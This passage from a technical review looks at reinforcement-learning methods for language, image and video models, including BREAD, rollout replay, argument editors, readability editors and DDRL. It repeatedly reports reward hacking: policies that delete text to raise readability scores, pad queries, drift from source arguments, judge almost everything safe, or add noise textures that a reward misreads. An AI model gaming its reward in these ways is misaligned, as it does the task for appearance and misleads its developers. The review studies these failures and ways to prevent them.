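Tan and colleagues also found that judges without special training tended to favor continuations that felt complete over those that fit the context. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did little better than chance at telling original suffixes from deliberately corrupted ones. The bias toward completeness could put human text at a disadvantage, because a human suffix is cut off at 128 tokens, while a policy can learn to finish within that limit. Fine-tuning improved Llama, the smaller of the two judges, and the prompt for both told them to ignore whether a continuation felt incomplete. The experiments don't measure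 whether the policy learned to write neat endings anyway.

In a later experiment, Tan and colleagues used only rollouts and also trained the policy to judge the safety of what it had just written. The continuations remained usable, with a quality score of 71.3 after ordinary text, and safety rose to 94.6. But in some versions, the policy called over 90% of texts safe in a test set where half were unsafe. As its writing became safer, most of the judgments it learned from were "safe". Training only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text fixed this.

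Human and rewritten suffixes seem to help most when the policy is weak. In another set of runs, Tan and colleagues trained the model from scratch, and the judge usually chose the human suffix or the rewrite early on, then chose rollouts more often as the policy improved. After 21,000 steps, reward-filtered training on a rollout and a rewrite won 32.4% of comparisons on ordinary text, compared with 5.3% for training on a human suffix and a rewrite. After unsafe text, training on the human suffix and the rewrite did better, winning 25.8% of comparisons against 12.1%.

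### Openings that help a policy find a reward

In mathematics and programming, answers can often be checked automatically. A small model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, which leaves GRPO with no successful attempt to compare with the failures. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that all eight of the model's attempts failed on nearly half of the problems in a batch.

When the policy's own attempts fail, the method gives it the first half of an expert solution, usually written by a larger model. The method shortens this hint if every new attempt succeeds and lengthens it if every attempt fails, until the attempts include both successes and failures. Suppose a solution has five steps and the policy gets each right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,125 attempts, but once in five when given the first four steps.

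BREAD matched or beat supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO while using about 20% of the tokens in the expert solutions, and used about 75% less compute than plain GRPO. Training a model to imitate the same kind of outside text can make it worse. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions from much stronger models, its accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 25.8% to 17.7% with one set of solutions and to 12.1% with another. A small model may be able to continue a solution even if it can't learn to write one from the start.

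A policy's own attempts can also supply useful starting points. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replay partial attempts to bring the success rate close to 50%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains 16 pairs of a success and a failure, compared with seven pairs when only one attempt succeeds. If most attempts fail, the method starts new ones from part of a successful attempt, and if most succeed, it starts them from part of a failed one.

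It also *masks* the replayed tokens, leaving them out of the training loss. Otherwise training would make those tokens more or less likely based on a continuation that the current policy wrote later. Samanta and colleagues apply the same rule to their resets.

On a benchmark of software repairs, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. In a mathematics experiment with a smaller model, replaying both kinds of opening cut the steps needed to reach the peak training score from 211 to 110. Replaying them without the failed openings cut the number only to 186. Most of the speedup therefore depended on replaying the model's own flawed work, so resets can help for reasons unrelated to the opening's quality or whether a human wrote it.

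These experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking. The researchers wanted to make successes easier to find, or to balance them with failures, and their rewards came from checking answers rather than from a learned model of human preferences. If the reward is flawed, a better search could also find exploits sooner. A saved opening that led to a high score might contain the first steps of an exploit, and replaying that opening would give the policy more chances to complete the exploit.

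### Using the rest of the human text as the answer

The human text after the cut can also provide the reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a policy to reason about a passage before predicting what comes next. The policy receives 1 point if its prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, it could get the point by guessing only the first letter.

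The training started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and used only the hard-to-predict tokens from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Afterward, the model predicted 23.8% of the hardest test tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting without reasoning. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

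Dong and colleagues argue that this kind of reward "inherently minimizes the risk of reward hacking", but they did not measure hacking. Exact matching does remove some exploits, since flattering language or a confident tone can't make a wrong token match. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so the policy gets full credit for a lucky guess or for a correct prediction that has nothing to do with its reasoning. Exact matching is also narrow, because many good continuations differ from the one a person wrote.

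*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser match. The policy predicts the next sentence, and a language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the real sentence. In a second task, the policy also sees the sentence after the gap. The researchers first compared each prediction with one real sentence, but this was too strict because predictions often ran on into later sentences. They then gave the judge several real sentences and had it check whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage.

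This makes the reward more flexible but brings back a fallible judge. A vague or very short prediction might pass because it agrees with almost any continuation. Li and colleagues don't report this exploit or a test for it. Their method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 31.3% to 39.4% on graduate-level science questions and from 77.8% to 80.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

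Tan and colleagues tried a similar reward with Llama 3, using a judge to check whether the predicted continuation matched the real one. The average score on five reasoning tests was 0.222 after supervised training on text with added reasoning, and 0.335 when they replaced part of that training with reinforcement learning, despite using fewer tokens in total. These tests have fixed answers, so the improvement can't come from learning to write what a judge scores highly.

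Dong et al. and Li et al. both trained without a KL penalty. Tying the reward to the real continuation may partly replace the penalty, but neither team compared runs with and without it.

Rewarding a policy for matching human text also works only if that text is worth matching. In their safety experiments, Tan and colleagues used documents with unsafe content so that the policy would learn to steer away from it. A reward for matching the original suffix would have taught the policy to continue the unsafe content.

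## Revising human-written text

A model that revises a text receives all of it and may change any word. In self-improving pretraining, a stronger model supplied the rewritten suffixes, but here the policy writes the revision and is rewarded for it. It can return a complete new version or a list of passages to change, each with its replacement. The reward usually combines how much the text has improved in some respect, how much of its meaning is kept, and how fluent it is.

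As in image editing, the policy can score well on preservation by changing almost nothing, or on improvement by discarding the source. With text, it can also easily delete whatever lowers the score.

### Editing inappropriate arguments

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to improve arguments from online discussions. They count an argument as inappropriate if it uses toxic emotions, shows no commitment to the discussion or is hard to understand. The model proposes edits sentence by sentence, and the writer can accept or reject each edit separately.

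Three classifiers check each edit:

- **Similarity:** An embedding model converts the sentence before and after the edit into lists of numbers. Their similarity must exceed 0.6757, a cutoff taken from human edits.
- **Fluency:** A classifier decides whether the edit makes the sentence less fluent. It learned from people's corrections, from the same corrections in reverse, and from judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash.
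- **Conformity:** A small language model learned the patterns in which people keep, delete, add and substitute words. An edit fails if its pattern is as surprising to this model as the most unusual 1% of human edits.

The human edits came from IteraTeR, a collection of 172,692 revisions to Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and news stories.

Let E be the set of proposed edits, and let h(e) be 1 if edit e passes all three checks and 0 otherwise. The edit-level reward is the share of edits that pass:

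r_edit = (1/|E|) · Σ h(e)

The argument-level reward applies only the passing edits, which gives a new argument a′. A fourth classifier, c_app, then scores its appropriateness:

r_arg = c_app(a′) if at least one edit passes, otherwise 0

The total reward is R = 0.5 · r_arg + 0.5 · r_edit.

This formula gives a policy little reason to return the argument untouched, but it can reward a trivial edit well. If the policy only capitalizes one letter, the edit passes every check and leaves the appropriateness score at 0.2, so R is 0.6. Five edits would get the same reward if three passed and raised appropriateness to 0.6. Multiplying the two rewards, much as FIRM did for image editors, would instead give 0.20 for the single edit and 0.36 for the five. In practice, the trained policy still proposed roughly 1,800 edits to the 225 test arguments, about as many as before training.

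The table compares it with an older method that used PPO to train another model, Alpaca, to rewrite whole arguments. Similarity is the BERTScore between the edited and original arguments. The last two columns show the share of arguments that the appropriateness classifier accepted after editing.

| Training | Edits passing all checks | Similarity to original | Accepted, all edits applied | Accepted, only passing edits applied |
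|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewriting, appropriateness only | 11.4% | 0.191 | 72.0% | 27.1% |
| Full rewriting, equal weight on similarity | 23.3% | 0.436 | 55.1% | 29.3% |
| Full rewriting, more weight on similarity | 47.5% | 0.829 | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| Llama before training | 54.3% | 0.707 | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Edits, appropriateness only | 31.6% | 0.326 | 89.8% | 32.4% |
| Edits, all three checks | 66.9% | 0.742 | 42.2% | 36.4% |

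When the reward measured only appropriateness, the share of accepted arguments more than doubled, and similarity to the original arguments fell by over half. Every training example began with a human-written argument, but the policy learned to replace most of it. The KL penalty was weak (β of about 0.002), so little else constrained the policy.

The three checks prevented this, but they also removed nearly all of the gain in appropriateness when every edit counted. The similarity and fluency checks probably contributed most, since without the conformity check, similarity stayed at 0.745 and the share of edits passing all three tests rose to 70.9%. The similarity check wasn't enough by itself. In a run with only that check, 95.1% of edits passed it, but the edited arguments as a whole had a similarity of just 0.376.

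Small changes also add up when the model edits its own output. Ziegenbein and colleagues ran the fully trained editor for 11 rounds, applying only the edits that passed. The share of accepted arguments rose from 42.2% to 66.2%, while similarity to the original fell from 0.742 to 0.499. Most individual edits still passed the similarity check in the last round. They describe the result as a drift toward generic appropriateness.

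Human raters preferred the drifted versions. Three native English speakers compared revisions of 100 arguments for overall quality, and they ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time, the first-round version 9%, and the full rewrite 1%. A large departure from the source is therefore not always reward hacking. It may produce a better argument that is no longer quite the author's, and raters judging overall quality won't necessarily notice that loss.

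Raters in the study scored individual edits for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The trained editor got 4.46, the untrained Llama 4.42 and full rewriting 3.97, so most of the advantage over full rewriting was present before the reward training. The study doesn't include human revisions of the same arguments, so it doesn't establish how close the trained editor comes to a human one.

### Raising readability by deleting text

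Some measures of writing quality reward deletion directly. Flesch Reading Ease, a common readability formula, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A 20-word sentence with 32 syllables scores about 51 on the Flesch reading ease scale. Deleting a five-word phrase that contains 12 of those syllables raises the score to about 79, even if the phrase held the main point.

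Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, trained a document editor with this formula as part of the reward. The training texts were essays, mostly by people learning English, and the method used no examples of corrected versions. At each sentence, the policy chooses to insert, delete, replace or do nothing. A separate network picks the words to change, and a frozen language model, BART, writes any new ones. The reward for each edit is

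R = 0.40 · readability gain + 0.35 · fluency gain + 0.25 · grammar gain − 2.0 · max(0, 0.85 − s) − 1.5 · max(0, 0.80 − ℓ)

where s is the similarity in meaning between the paragraph before and after the edit, and ℓ is the new length divided by the old. The fluency gain is the fall in *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising the text is to the language model GPT-2. The penalties apply only when similarity drops below 0.85 or the edit removes more than a fifth of the paragraph.

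When Parkar and colleagues removed the penalty for lost meaning, the policy learned to delete text. The readability gain rose from 10.1 to 14.2 points, but the texts kept only 55% of their length, compared with 97% under the full reward. Similarity to the original fell from 0.93 to 0.62, and the rate of successful corrections fell from 56.2% to 18.5%. This is reward hacking by the usual definition, and it happened even though every episode used a human-written source.

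The method also limits each edit to five tokens and allows the editor at most five edits per visit to a paragraph and three such visits per document. These limits matter because both penalties compare a paragraph with the version just before it, not with the original. Test paragraphs average about 65 tokens, so a five-token deletion removes about 8% and never triggers the length penalty. It would rarely push similarity below 0.85 either, so the formulas don't fully explain why the meaning penalty made such a large difference. Comparing each version with the original document would protect better against a series of small losses.

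The researchers also tested the editor on measures outside the reward. Three linguists rated revisions of 200 paragraphs without knowing which system had made them. For preserving meaning, they gave RLDE 4.9 out of 5 and GPT-4 a 4.5. They judged 12.4% of RLDE's edits unnecessary, compared with 22.1% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored slightly higher for overall quality, 4.6 against 4.4. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The ratings suggest that the full reward improved the essays and not only their readability scores.

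### Copying and padding

A reward that blocks deletion may encourage copying. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) uses GRPO to train a model to simplify Wikipedia articles for language learners. One part of the reward is the share of content words at or below the learner's level, which the policy could raise by dropping difficult words. Another part checks whether meaning is preserved, giving a sentence full credit if it and its simplified version imply each other, and half credit if only one implies the other. Shortening "The old bridge collapsed in 1907" to "The bridge collapsed" would get half credit, because the original implies the shortened version but not the reverse.

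An exact copy of the source would pass this check perfectly, so Jeong and colleagues subtract a small penalty for difficult words that appear in both the source and the output. They also tell the model that judges coherence to mark down repetitive, formulaic phrasing, another exploit they anticipated.

Policies can also exploit a reward by adding text. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. During a pilot, the model learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. This raised its reward because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video. The reward also ignored everything beyond a length limit, so padding past that point did not lower the score.

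### What chatbots do to students' essays

Most people who ask a chatbot to revise their writing use a finished product and can't see how it was trained. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot revisions with human ones, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student revised their essay after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions: improve the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix only the grammar, complete it, or expand it.

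To measure changes in meaning, they converted each draft into an embedding and plotted the embeddings on the two axes of greatest variation. Students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved essays farther, mostly in the same direction, and into a region that contained no human essay. This happened even when the models were asked for minimal edits. The shift was largest for GPT-5 mini and smallest for Claude Haiku. Other embedding models gave similar results.

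The plots are limited evidence of lost variety. If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, the essays would still differ from one another as much as before. Variety falls because the revised essays also end up closer together. And 86 student essays on one topic cover only a small part of human writing, so a newspaper columnist's essay might fall in the region where no student essay does.

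Word counts support the finding without relying on embeddings. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies P of the first draft and Q of the revision:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The score compares each text with their average, M, so it stays finite even when one text contains words the other lacks. The students' own revisions scored around 0.2 to 0.3. With general instructions and expert feedback, Claude Haiku's revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

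The models also changed the style. When asked for minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' revisions also increased both positive and negative emotional language.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the country might not be ready for self-driving cars because their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

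Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may favor text that most readers find convincing, regardless of what the author meant. Their experiment can't test this explanation because all three models had already finished training. The habits could also come from pretraining or from training on examples of good answers. A test would require having one model revise the same drafts before and after its reward training.

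### Edits to scientific abstracts

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models revise, as well as the revised text. They analyzed 869 keystroke recordings of people editing abstracts for 45 computer science papers. Half of the abstracts were the originals and half were AI-generated versions. About 62% of the bursts of continuous editing changed a phrase, 29% a sentence or more, and 9% a single word.

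The researchers then chose 200 bursts and asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the same passages. The models made broader changes than the people had. Telling them to stay within a word, phrase or sentence narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

In another test, the models edited whole abstracts using a list of the linguistic qualities that the researchers would measure. Abstracts in the weaker half rose from an average percentile of 26.8 to 46.7. In the stronger half, coherence fell by 13.9 points and economy of wording rose by 4.8. Texts chosen for very high or low scores are likely to move somewhat toward the middle whenever someone rewrites them, so this pattern doesn't prove that the models pull prose toward the average, but it is consistent with the convergence in the student essays. When the models had to match the scope of the human edits, their gains on the weakest abstracts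 shrank by an average of 4.6 points.

### Limiting how much a model changes

Starting from human text keeps a revision close to human writing only if something limits the size or kind of edit. Asking the model to preserve the source helps somewhat. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) tested this on computer code, inserting small bugs so that the smallest possible fix was known. Leading models often rewrote far more than necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a bug that required changing only one. Telling models to keep as much of the original as possible reduced the average excess change from 19.5% to 13.1% of the code's length and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points.

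Zhu and colleagues also trained models to make minimal repairs, so their study tests training methods more directly than studies of finished chatbots do. Models that imitated example repairs did poorly on new kinds of bug. Reinforcement learning worked best, with 78.2% of repairs working and an excess change of only 0.050. Training on rollouts therefore doesn't always cause over-editing. Code is an easier case than prose, though, because automatic tests can check whether a repair works.

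A model that outputs edits instead of a new text can still change too much. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained two small models on the same examples. One moves a cursor through the draft, inserting and deleting words, and the other rewrites the whole text. The cursor model's revisions scored higher on a measure that rewards appropriate additions and deletions, but the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes limiting edits without any training, by sampling several corrections from one model and keeping only the edits that recur.

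None of these experiments used the same reward to train one policy on human drafts and another on model-written drafts. Such a test would need the two sets of drafts to be similar in quality, because a draft's initial quality may affect how much it improves. When Da Silva and colleagues examined the human editing bursts, the initial quality of the text explained about 8.5% of the variation in improvement, while whether a person or a model had written it explained 0.4%.

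## Penalizing departure from real data while keeping rollouts

Real data can also enter training through a penalty instead of through the rollouts. The policy generates its outputs from scratch and is rewarded for them, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a separate term in the objective penalizes it for assigning low probability to a set of real examples. The largest test of this idea used data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), a method for image and video generators that Ye and colleagues at Stanford and NVIDIA released in December 2025. Researchers had trained language models with a similar term several years earlier.

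### Mixing pretraining text into reward training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, starting from GPT-3. The objective was

average of [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] over the policy's outputs + γ · average of log π(x) over pretraining text

The part in brackets is the reward minus the usual reverse-KL penalty. The last part is ordinary next-token training, which amounts to a forward-KL penalty toward the pretraining text.

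With a suitable γ, the pretraining text reversed the losses that reward training had caused on SQuADv2 and DROP, two reading-comprehension tests, and reduced reward only slightly. Raising β instead lowered reward considerably and never fully restored either score. Pretraining text therefore preserved abilities better than a stronger KL penalty. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar benefit in mathematics and coding from replay, which brings earlier examples back into training.

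None of this is evidence about reward hacking. Human raters liked InstructGPT's answers about equally with and without the pretraining text. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the pretraining text did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size, perhaps because internet text contains many of the misconceptions in the test.

### Why the usual penalty may fail

Ye and colleagues blame reward hacking in image and video generators partly on the usual reverse KL penalty, because it relies on the policy's own outputs. Passaro and colleagues explain that developers typically approximate this penalty in diffusion and flow models by giving the policy and the reference model the same partly denoised image and squaring the difference between their predictions.

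The policy generates that picture, so once it starts producing strange pictures, the reference model may predict poorly because they are unlike its training data. The policy and the reference model began with the same weights, so they may make similar mistakes and incur only a small penalty. Reward models are also unreliable on unfamiliar pictures, according to NVIDIA's summary of the project, so the reward and the penalty could fail together.

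The main supporting evidence is a run with β = 0.1, ten times the value the researchers later used in their main comparison. The KL divergence stayed stable throughout, but videos from late in training had unrealistic noise textures.

This run shows that hacking can occur while the KL divergence is stable. One possible reason is that the reference model is unreliable. Another is that a stable divergence limits how far the policy moves, but not which outputs it moves toward. Even if the reference model's probabilities were perfectly accurate, a policy with a divergence of 10 could always produce a kind of picture that the reference model produces once in about 22,000 attempts. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the reference model's errors on the noisy videos.

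Other experiments with KL penalties have had mixed results:

- Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained language models on mathematics. Penalties up to β = 0.1 only delayed a decline in test scores, while β = 1 prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving.
- *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made an image generator less prone to hacking but limited its performance.
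- *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes an adaptive KL penalty that led to fewer blank white backgrounds and kept the reward high.

The usual penalty can therefore help in some settings, especially when developers adjust its strength well.

### How DDRL works

DDRL replaces the reverse-KL penalty with ordinary diffusion training on a dataset. In the video experiments, one round works as follows:

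1. Take a prompt and its matching video from the dataset.
2. Have the policy generate eight videos for the prompt.
3. Score them with the reward model and update the policy as in GRPO.
4. Add noise to the dataset video, have the policy predict that noise, and penalize the squared error.

The reward still comes entirely from rollouts, and only the penalty uses the dataset. Because the penalty requires no copy of the reference model, DDRL can run with about as many network evaluations as DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty, and half as many as FlowGRPO, which uses reverse KL.

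The penalty in step 4 is computed on real videos, not the policy's own, so it can't directly penalize a hacked one. It probably works because both terms train the same network, so a weight change that adds noise textures to generated videos may also worsen predictions on real ones. This connection should be strongest at high noise levels, where half-denoised real and generated videos look much alike.

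### The ideal policy and the practical version

The theoretical version of DDRL maximizes

J(π) = average of λ((r(y) − Z)/β) under π − KL(q‖π), with λ(u) = −exp(−u)

where q is the data distribution and Z is a constant. The function λ increases with the reward but flattens out at high values. Ye and colleagues prove that minimizing this forward KL is equivalent to minimizing a weighted form of the ordinary diffusion loss on the data.

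To find the best policy, consider how J changes when the probability of one output rises slightly. The reward term contributes −exp(−(r(y) − Z)/β), and the KL term contributes q(y)/π(y). At the optimum, their sum must be the same for every output, or moving probability from one output to another would raise J. If Z has the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1, that sum is zero, which gives

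π(y) = q(y) · exp((r(y) − Z)/β)

The optimum is therefore the data distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. It has the same form as the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty, with the data in place of the reference model, so it gives the same protection against rare exploits.

The practical version drops λ and uses GRPO's standardized scores directly, which keeps the rewards on a comparable scale. It also drops the theoretical weights on different noise levels to stabilize training.

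Dropping λ removes the theorem's protection against rare exploits. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a plain reward with a forward-KL penalty:

π(y) = β · q(y) / (μ − r(y))

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the earlier example of a dull picture, a good picture and an exploit, with rewards of 0, 1 and 8 and β = 1, gives these results:

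| How often the exploit occurs in the data | Its share at the optimum with λ | Its share without λ |
|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand | 64% | 87% |
| Once in a million | 0.2% | 87% |
| Never (limiting case) | 0% | 87% |

Forward KL penalizes the policy for an output that isn't in the data only by as much as that output takes probability away from real examples. A high enough reward outweighs this penalty. With λ, high rewards have diminishing value, which prevents them from outweighing it.

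The percentages don't predict what happens in a real DDRL run, which uses standardized scores and stops long before reaching an optimum. The theorem also describes a different algorithm from the one used in the experiments, so the main evidence for DDRL is the experimental results.

### Human votes on generated videos

Ye and colleagues trained versions of NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Each model learned both to generate videos from text and to animate a starting image. Some runs used VideoAlign as the reward, which averages scores for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality. Others used VBench, which averages five measures such as smooth motion and a consistent background. The project used about a million GPU-hours.

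Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons between DDRL's videos and videos from DanceGRPO, FlowGRPO or the original model. The results below are the VideoAlign rewards.

| Model and task | Original | DanceGRPO | FlowGRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, from text | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 |
| 2B, from an image | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 |
| 14B, from text | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 |
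| 14B, from an image | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 |

The voters preferred DDRL to every alternative in all four settings and in the runs with VBench. When the 2B model generated videos from text, DanceGRPO earned a much higher reward than DDRL, but DDRL's share of wins in the votes between them was 10.5 percentage points higher than its share of losses. DanceGRPO raised the scores for motion and visual quality but lowered text alignment from 1.69 to 1.50. DDRL raised all three scores, including text alignment to 1.76.

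That result alone doesn't show that DDRL hacks less at a given reward, because DanceGRPO had optimized the reward further. The 14B results are more informative. For videos generated from text, DDRL had both the highest reward and the most favorable votes. For videos generated from an image, FlowGRPO and DDRL had nearly equal rewards, and voters still preferred DDRL. Ye and colleagues attribute DDRL's smaller lead with the 14B model to the lower learning rate they used to keep the other methods from hacking.

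FlowGRPO didn't increase the 2B model's reward. The VideoAlign reward stayed at 0.408 and the VBench reward at 0.830 for videos generated from text, and the VideoAlign reward fell slightly for videos generated from an image. FlowGRPO's loss to DDRL in those settings isn't evidence of reward hacking, because the proxy reward never rose. FlowGRPO also generated its training videos in 10 denoising steps, compared with 20 for the other methods, so the type of penalty may not explain its poor results.

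The contrast was clearer after longer training. By 256 rounds, reward hacking had made DanceGRPO's and FlowGRPO's videos worse than the original model's, which is why the main comparison stops at 128. Over the extra rounds, DDRL's text-to-video reward rose from 0.604 to 0.627 with no loss of voter preference. But its reward was rising slowly by then and never reached DanceGRPO's 0.715, so the data term may have delayed hacking by limiting optimization.

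About half of the fifteen voters were authors on the paper. They didn't know which method had made each video, and the order was random, but people who had worked with these models might recognize a method's typical flaws. Separate results for the other voters would help rule this out.

The data term may also have improved the videos for reasons unrelated to hacking. It trained DDRL on real videos resembling the test set, while the other methods received only the prompts and starting images. The benefit from this extra training was probably small, because the model had already trained on this collection and the reward training used at most 8,000 examples. But in another experiment, DDRL largely replaced ordinary fine-tuning. Applied directly to a pretrained model, it reached about the same reward and diffusion loss as 20,000 rounds of fine-tuning followed by DDRL. A run with the data term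 and no reward would measure how much the extra training alone improves the videos.

Ye and colleagues suggest using the diffusion loss as a warning sign of reward hacking, since most outputs are hacked once the loss has risen by more than 10%. The loss is less useful for judging DDRL, which directly trains the model to keep it low.

DDRL also relies on a frozen reward model, as *HPSv3++* notes. The data term can slow the drift that makes the reward model's scores less accurate, but it can't correct the scores.

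### Using the model's own images as the dataset

Ye and colleagues also tested DDRL without real data. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text, using images generated by the original model as the dataset. The text in those images was often inaccurate, so the policy could learn little about the task from them, but their backgrounds and styles varied.

The researchers chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy. The last two columns are scores that training did not optimize.

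| Training | Text accuracy (proxy reward) | DDRL's lead in votes | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | Not reported | 0.865 | 1.13 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 53.0 points | 0.837 | 0.80 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 22.1 points | 0.855 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | — | 0.865 | 1.14 |

DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO tended to simplify the pictures and put large captions in the middle. DDRL kept the original model's style and realism, and its PickScore and ImageReward hardly changed. Its text accuracy was about two percentage points lower than theirs, which seems too small to explain leads of 22 and 53 points.

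A fixed anchor therefore helped without any real data. FlowGRPO and DDRL both penalized the policy for moving away from the same original model. FlowGRPO used reverse KL on the policy's own samples, while DDRL used forward KL on samples collected before training. This difference probably explains much of DDRL's advantage, although DDRL also used a lower learning rate than the standard FlowGRPO setup.

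We can't tell from these experiments whether real data protect better than generated data, because Ye and colleagues didn't train the same image generator with photographs in the dataset and didn't run a matching video experiment with generated videos. Photographs might protect better because they contain fewer of the original model's flaws, but they could also pull the policy away from what it does well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found, in a simplified setting, that learning from new data with forward KL damaged a model's existing distribution more than learning with reverse KL.

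Passaro and colleagues also used generated pictures as an anchor. In one version of their method, each picture x receives an extra reward:

extra reward = average distance from x to the policy's other pictures − average distance from x to the original model's pictures

The method favors pictures that differ from the rest of the policy's output but stay close to what the original model would produce. It needs only eight pictures from the original model for each prompt. Passaro and colleagues used it alongside the ordinary penalty. At a GenEval score of 0.96, their three versions drifted 111 to 114 units from the original model, compared with 120 for the ordinary penalty alone. ImageReward and PickScore scores were similar, so the method reduced drift without a clear gain in quality. It also preserves the original model's biases.

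The original model's pictures can also serve as a standard for judging new ones. Ban and colleagues used them to catch flaws that are hard to detect in a single picture, such as a gradual change in style. A detector compares the policy's picture with one the original model made for the same prompt, and training penalizes the unwanted change.

For language models, Huang and colleagues anchored training by adding one correct solution from an earlier checkpoint to each group of the policy's own attempts. They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training had made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worse after its best checkpoint, so they resumed from that checkpoint with both changes. The model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6 to 45.8. Without the added solutions, training eventually collapsed.

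The anchor worked better when the researchers periodically replaced the old checkpoint with a newer one. Huang and colleagues distinguish the problem they studied from classic reward hacking, because their reward checked for correct answers and the policy failed to generalize to new problems. But their results show that samples from the model's own past can stabilize training without human-written solutions.

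### Training a discriminator on reference images

Another approach uses outside images to correct the reward. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with GRPO using a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell two groups of images apart. They had noticed that existing reward models gave low scores to many high-quality images, so they retrained the reward model to score a set of reference images above the policy's latest outputs.

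With PickScore as the reward, they compared the average scores of the policy's pictures and the reference pictures during training. When the policy's pictures scored higher, they took this as a sign of possible hacking and adjusted the last two layers of PickScore's image network, which lowers the reward for whatever the policy has learned to exploit.

A rule that checks whether text is legible can't be trained this way. For that task, Mao and colleagues combined text accuracy with a score for similarity to a reference image.

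The results come close to a comparison at equal proxy reward:

| Proxy reward | Original model | FlowGRPO | With reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.70 | 22.82 | 22.78 |
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Experts compared images for 100 prompts in each setting, with three people judging each pair. They preferred the image quality of the model trained with reference images to FlowGRPO's 70.0% of the time in the PickScore runs, and its aesthetics 85.3% of the time in the text runs. A version of FlowGRPO with a KL penalty reached only 21.84 for PickScore and 0.80 for text accuracy, so the penalty's effect at the same reward is unclear.

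Another generator, Qwen-Image, made the reference images, eight for each prompt. The experiment therefore supports using outside images but doesn't test whether they need to be real. The policy may also have improved by learning to imitate Qwen-Image.

Mao and colleagues tested imitation with a third kind of reward. They attached a small classifier to DINOv2, a network that represents the content and texture of images, and trained the classifier to separate the references from the policy's pictures. The reward was higher for pictures that the classifier scored as more like the references. In over 70% of comparisons, experts preferred this model to one fine-tuned directly on examples, for both aesthetics and quality. Imitation through ordinary fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement. About 200 reference images gave nearly the same similarity score as the full set.

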